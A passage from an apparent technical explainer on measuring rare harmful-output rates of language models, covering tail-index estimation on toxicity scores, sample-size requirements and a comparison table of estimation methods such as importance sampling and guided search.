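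- **Scores with a ceiling.** Detoxify's scores can't exceed 1, and many toxic responses score just below that. The fitted index was around 0.9 to 1.2, which suggests a very heavy tail. After a transformation that removes the ceiling, all four indices were between −0.18 and zero.
- **A lucky threshold.** Zhou tried five thresholds, and at one of them a pair of models did seem to differ. The difference didn't hold up at neighbouring thresholds.

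A standard test of fit accepted the misleading curves in the pilot, so a curve that fits well can still have the wrong shape. The test can miss the error because small differences in shape are visible only in large samples. To detect a difference d between two tail indices near zero, an analyst needs at least about 15.7/d² values above the threshold for each model. For a difference of 0.1, that is 1,570 values per model, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

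The negative result is narrow because only one pair of models was similar enough in the usual measures to test the hypothesis. Their indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.1 that Zhou had set, and the test had only about a 46% chance of detecting a true difference of exactly 0.1. Zhou presents the checks as the paper's contribution and doesn't conclude that tail shapes are useless for evaluating language models.

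The experiment doesn't refute the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who predicted a different quantity and assumed a tail shape instead of measuring one. The corrected indices are all fairly close to zero, which even fits the Gumbel assumption reasonably well. But the experiment suggests that a developer would find it hard to check that assumption on a new model. By the formula Zhou uses, an index estimated from ten values has a standard error of about 0.32. That is larger than the gap between the exponential column and either of the others in the earlier table, so a developer couldn't tell from the ten highest values which column applies.

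### Choosing a method

| Method | Main assumption | Access needed | Lowest rate reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Random, independent samples | Prompts and replies | About 3/n | Upper bound at a stated confidence |
| Importance sampling | The altered model fails in all the ways the original does | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000, checked against counts | Estimate |
| Extrapolation between two models | The logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing in a straight line | Token probabilities from both versions | About 1 in 100,000 | Estimate |
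| Guided search | An answer that turns harmful stays harmful | Token probabilities and activations | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ | Guaranteed lower bound |
| Forecast from the top ten prompts | The tail keeps its shape, and prompts come from the same source | Token probabilities, or many replies per prompt | The worst of 90,000 prompts | Estimate |

Plain sampling is the only method in the table that gives a guaranteed upper bound, and an evaluator can report that bound alongside an estimate from another method. For example, 3,000 clean responses to a prompt might give an upper bound of one in 1,000, while importance sampling gives an estimate of one in 100,000. The bound is enough if the developer can tolerate a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the limit is one in 10,000, the bound is too high to show that the model meets it, so the decision depends entirely on whether the altered model used for importance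 sampling fails in the same ways as the original.

The evaluator can test that assumption by repeating the estimate with a second altered model made differently, for instance by fine-tuning instead of steering. If the estimate is one in 100,000 with the first model and one in 10,000 with the second, the first has probably missed a kind of failure, and reading the second model's harmful responses may show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models could have missed the same kind of failure.
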